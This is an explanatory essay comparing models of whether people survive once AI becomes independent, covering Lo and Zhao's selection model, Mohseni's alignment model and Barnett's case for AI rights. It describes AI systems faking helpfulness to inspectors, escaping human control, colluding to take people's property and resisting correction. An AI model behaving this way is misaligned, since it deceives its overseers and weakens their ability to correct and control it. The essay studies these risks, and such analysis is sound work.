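Natural selection might favour some helpful AI but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, that AI activity devoted to its own spread makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, more than half of AI activity must be helpful for people to survive alongside fast-growing AI. With the failure rate and costs in the table, selection never favours a helpful share above 20%.

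Keeping even 10% of AI activity helpful would require stricter conditions than keeping any of it helpful. People would have to restore the right copies about 92% of the time instead of 86%, or the AI's own ability to recover would have to stay below 10% instead of 20%.

In this model, an AI that depends completely on people for repairs can't drive them to extinction. As the human population shrinks, it repairs fewer systems, so AI declines too and people recover. That protection is gone if AI can grow without people. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories in which it could, all with the same starting point but different failures. People escaped decline within ten human generations in 52% of them. In the two histories they describe in detail, people survived when AI had five early failures and died out when it had only one. The additional failures slowed AI's growth, which gave people time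 to build up their ability to help. The 52% reflects the values that Lo and Zhao chose and is not a forecast.

While people still decide which AI systems may operate, they can also punish unhelpful ones, but harsher penalties are not always better. Lo and Zhao give an example in which really helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking help reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. An AI that really helps grows fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's growth. Below that range, an AI grows faster by ignoring people's demands, and above it, by faking help, because an honest AI risks a severe penalty whenever an inspector errs.

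Good behaviour that depends on penalties may also fade after people lose the power to impose them. If being helpful reduces AI's growth by 5% per cycle and brings no benefit, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems falls to about 8% of its original value after fifty cycles. Lo and Zhao expect AI to go through fifty cycles in one human generation.

### Would an independent AI have any reason to harm people?

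Not everyone thinks that people will be in danger once AI no longer needs them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues for giving AI legal rights. In the discussion under the post, Barnett adds that people will also be less of an obstacle as they lose influence. It might become easier for AI to harm them, but "it would simultaneously become less important to do so". Barnett compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of anyone else's goals and would be worth opposing only if they ran the world's major governments.

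Barnett recognises that people often harm wild animals without meaning to, for example by clearing a forest, but gives three reasons why people might fare better under more capable AI. People can negotiate and make agreements, which animals can't. AI systems might adopt rules against harming weaker parties because they could one day be the weaker party themselves. And people might enhance their own abilities enough to keep up with AI.

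A critic in the same discussion replies that AI systems with no concern for people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. People might offer them a deal to avoid a fight, but over time people would have less to offer and less ability to fight back. The critic also doubts that social rules would hold. Most people want to do what those around them approve of, and they usually outnumber the few who don't, but that might not be true in a society of AI systems.

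Another reason for hope is that species avoid or ignore each other much more often than they exterminate each other. People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish, but swimmers find it easier to stay out of their way, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. On this view, capability alone is no reason to expect an AI to destroy people.

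The point about capability is reasonable, but the examples show little about how people would fare. Unlike plankton, a rainforest frog lives on land that people want to build on, and loggers can destroy its home without noticing it. People live on farmland, use rivers and burn fuel, so an AI that wanted those things would affect them more as loggers affect the frog than as swimmers affect plankton. Any survey of today's species also leaves out those that people have already driven to extinction.

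Some highly unequal partnerships have lasted a very long time. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, are the remains of bacteria that began living inside other cells long ago. Mohseni points out that such partnerships last because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Domestic animals survive on terms their owners set, which is not what people hope for from AI.

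### AI that is easy to satisfy

People would be much safer if AI wanted only things that were easy to provide, because an AI that already had what it wanted would have little reason to seize power. For example, an AI might want high marks for its work, and developers could give it high marks as long as they never caught it undermining their control.

A limited goal would also make commensalism less fragile. In Mohseni's basic model, the AI can always use more resources, so it achieves less if it leaves any to people. Suppose instead that a fully independent AI could completely achieve its goal with 60% of the resources. People could then have up to 40% without hindering the AI, and any share above the 25% they need would leave them better off than before AI. This example extends the model and is not one of Mohseni's results. People also might not get the 40%, because an AI with no use for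 it would have no reason to give it to them.

Mohseni's own calculations support part of this hope. He looked at cases where AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do people great harm in a conflict. In the middle case, the required alignment was 0.984 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, but only 0.511 if it didn't.

One problem is that an AI may have several goals. If nine-tenths of its motivation is to get high marks and one-tenth is to gain power, then once it has the marks, the desire for power may determine what it does. Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants and convince it that they will keep their side of the bargain. Competition could also undermine the arrangement. If AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, those content with little will become rarer relative to those that always want more,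 unless people deliberately choose the contented ones.

Even an AI with modest goals might resist correction, because correction could stop it from achieving them, so frequent correction helps people only if the AI is willing to accept it. Mohseni models people who value the ability to correct AI so highly that no amount of wealth would make up for losing it. They need some alignment however limited the AI's goal is, and more the more often they would correct it. For example, if they give control a weight of 0.5 and the AI can fully achieve its goal, the minimum alignment is about 0.17 when they would correct it 10% of the time and 0.50 when they would correct it 50% of the time.

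### Limitless goals and competition for land and energy

The pessimistic and hopeful arguments differ mainly in what they assume about the AI's goals and the resources it needs.

| | AI needs the same land and energy as people | AI can get what it needs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It always wants more | People lose out unless AI cares about them or they can impose large costs on it | People are safe until it wants what they have too |
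| It is easy to satisfy | People are safe if enough is left after AI has taken what it wants | People keep at least what they had before AI |

Mohseni warns that people would lose out, and Noah Smith makes an exception to his own argument about comparative advantage. Both points apply only if the AI seeks resources that people use.

Barnett's argument works best if AI gets its resources from places where people don't live or grow food. A data centre in an empty desert with its own solar panels takes little from anyone, but one that draws on a town's river and power grid may take a lot. The hunter-gatherer comparison has the same weakness. Few people have reason to fight hunter-gatherers, but farmers, miners and loggers have often wanted their land.

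The assumption that AI will always want more is harder to judge. Resources help with almost any open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, but developers might be able to build AI with limited goals. The AI's own wishes may also matter less than those of its owners. An insurer that tells its AI agents to increase profits every year has given them a goal with no limit, even if the agents want nothing for themselves. In that case, α in Mohseni's model measures how much the owners care about everyone else.
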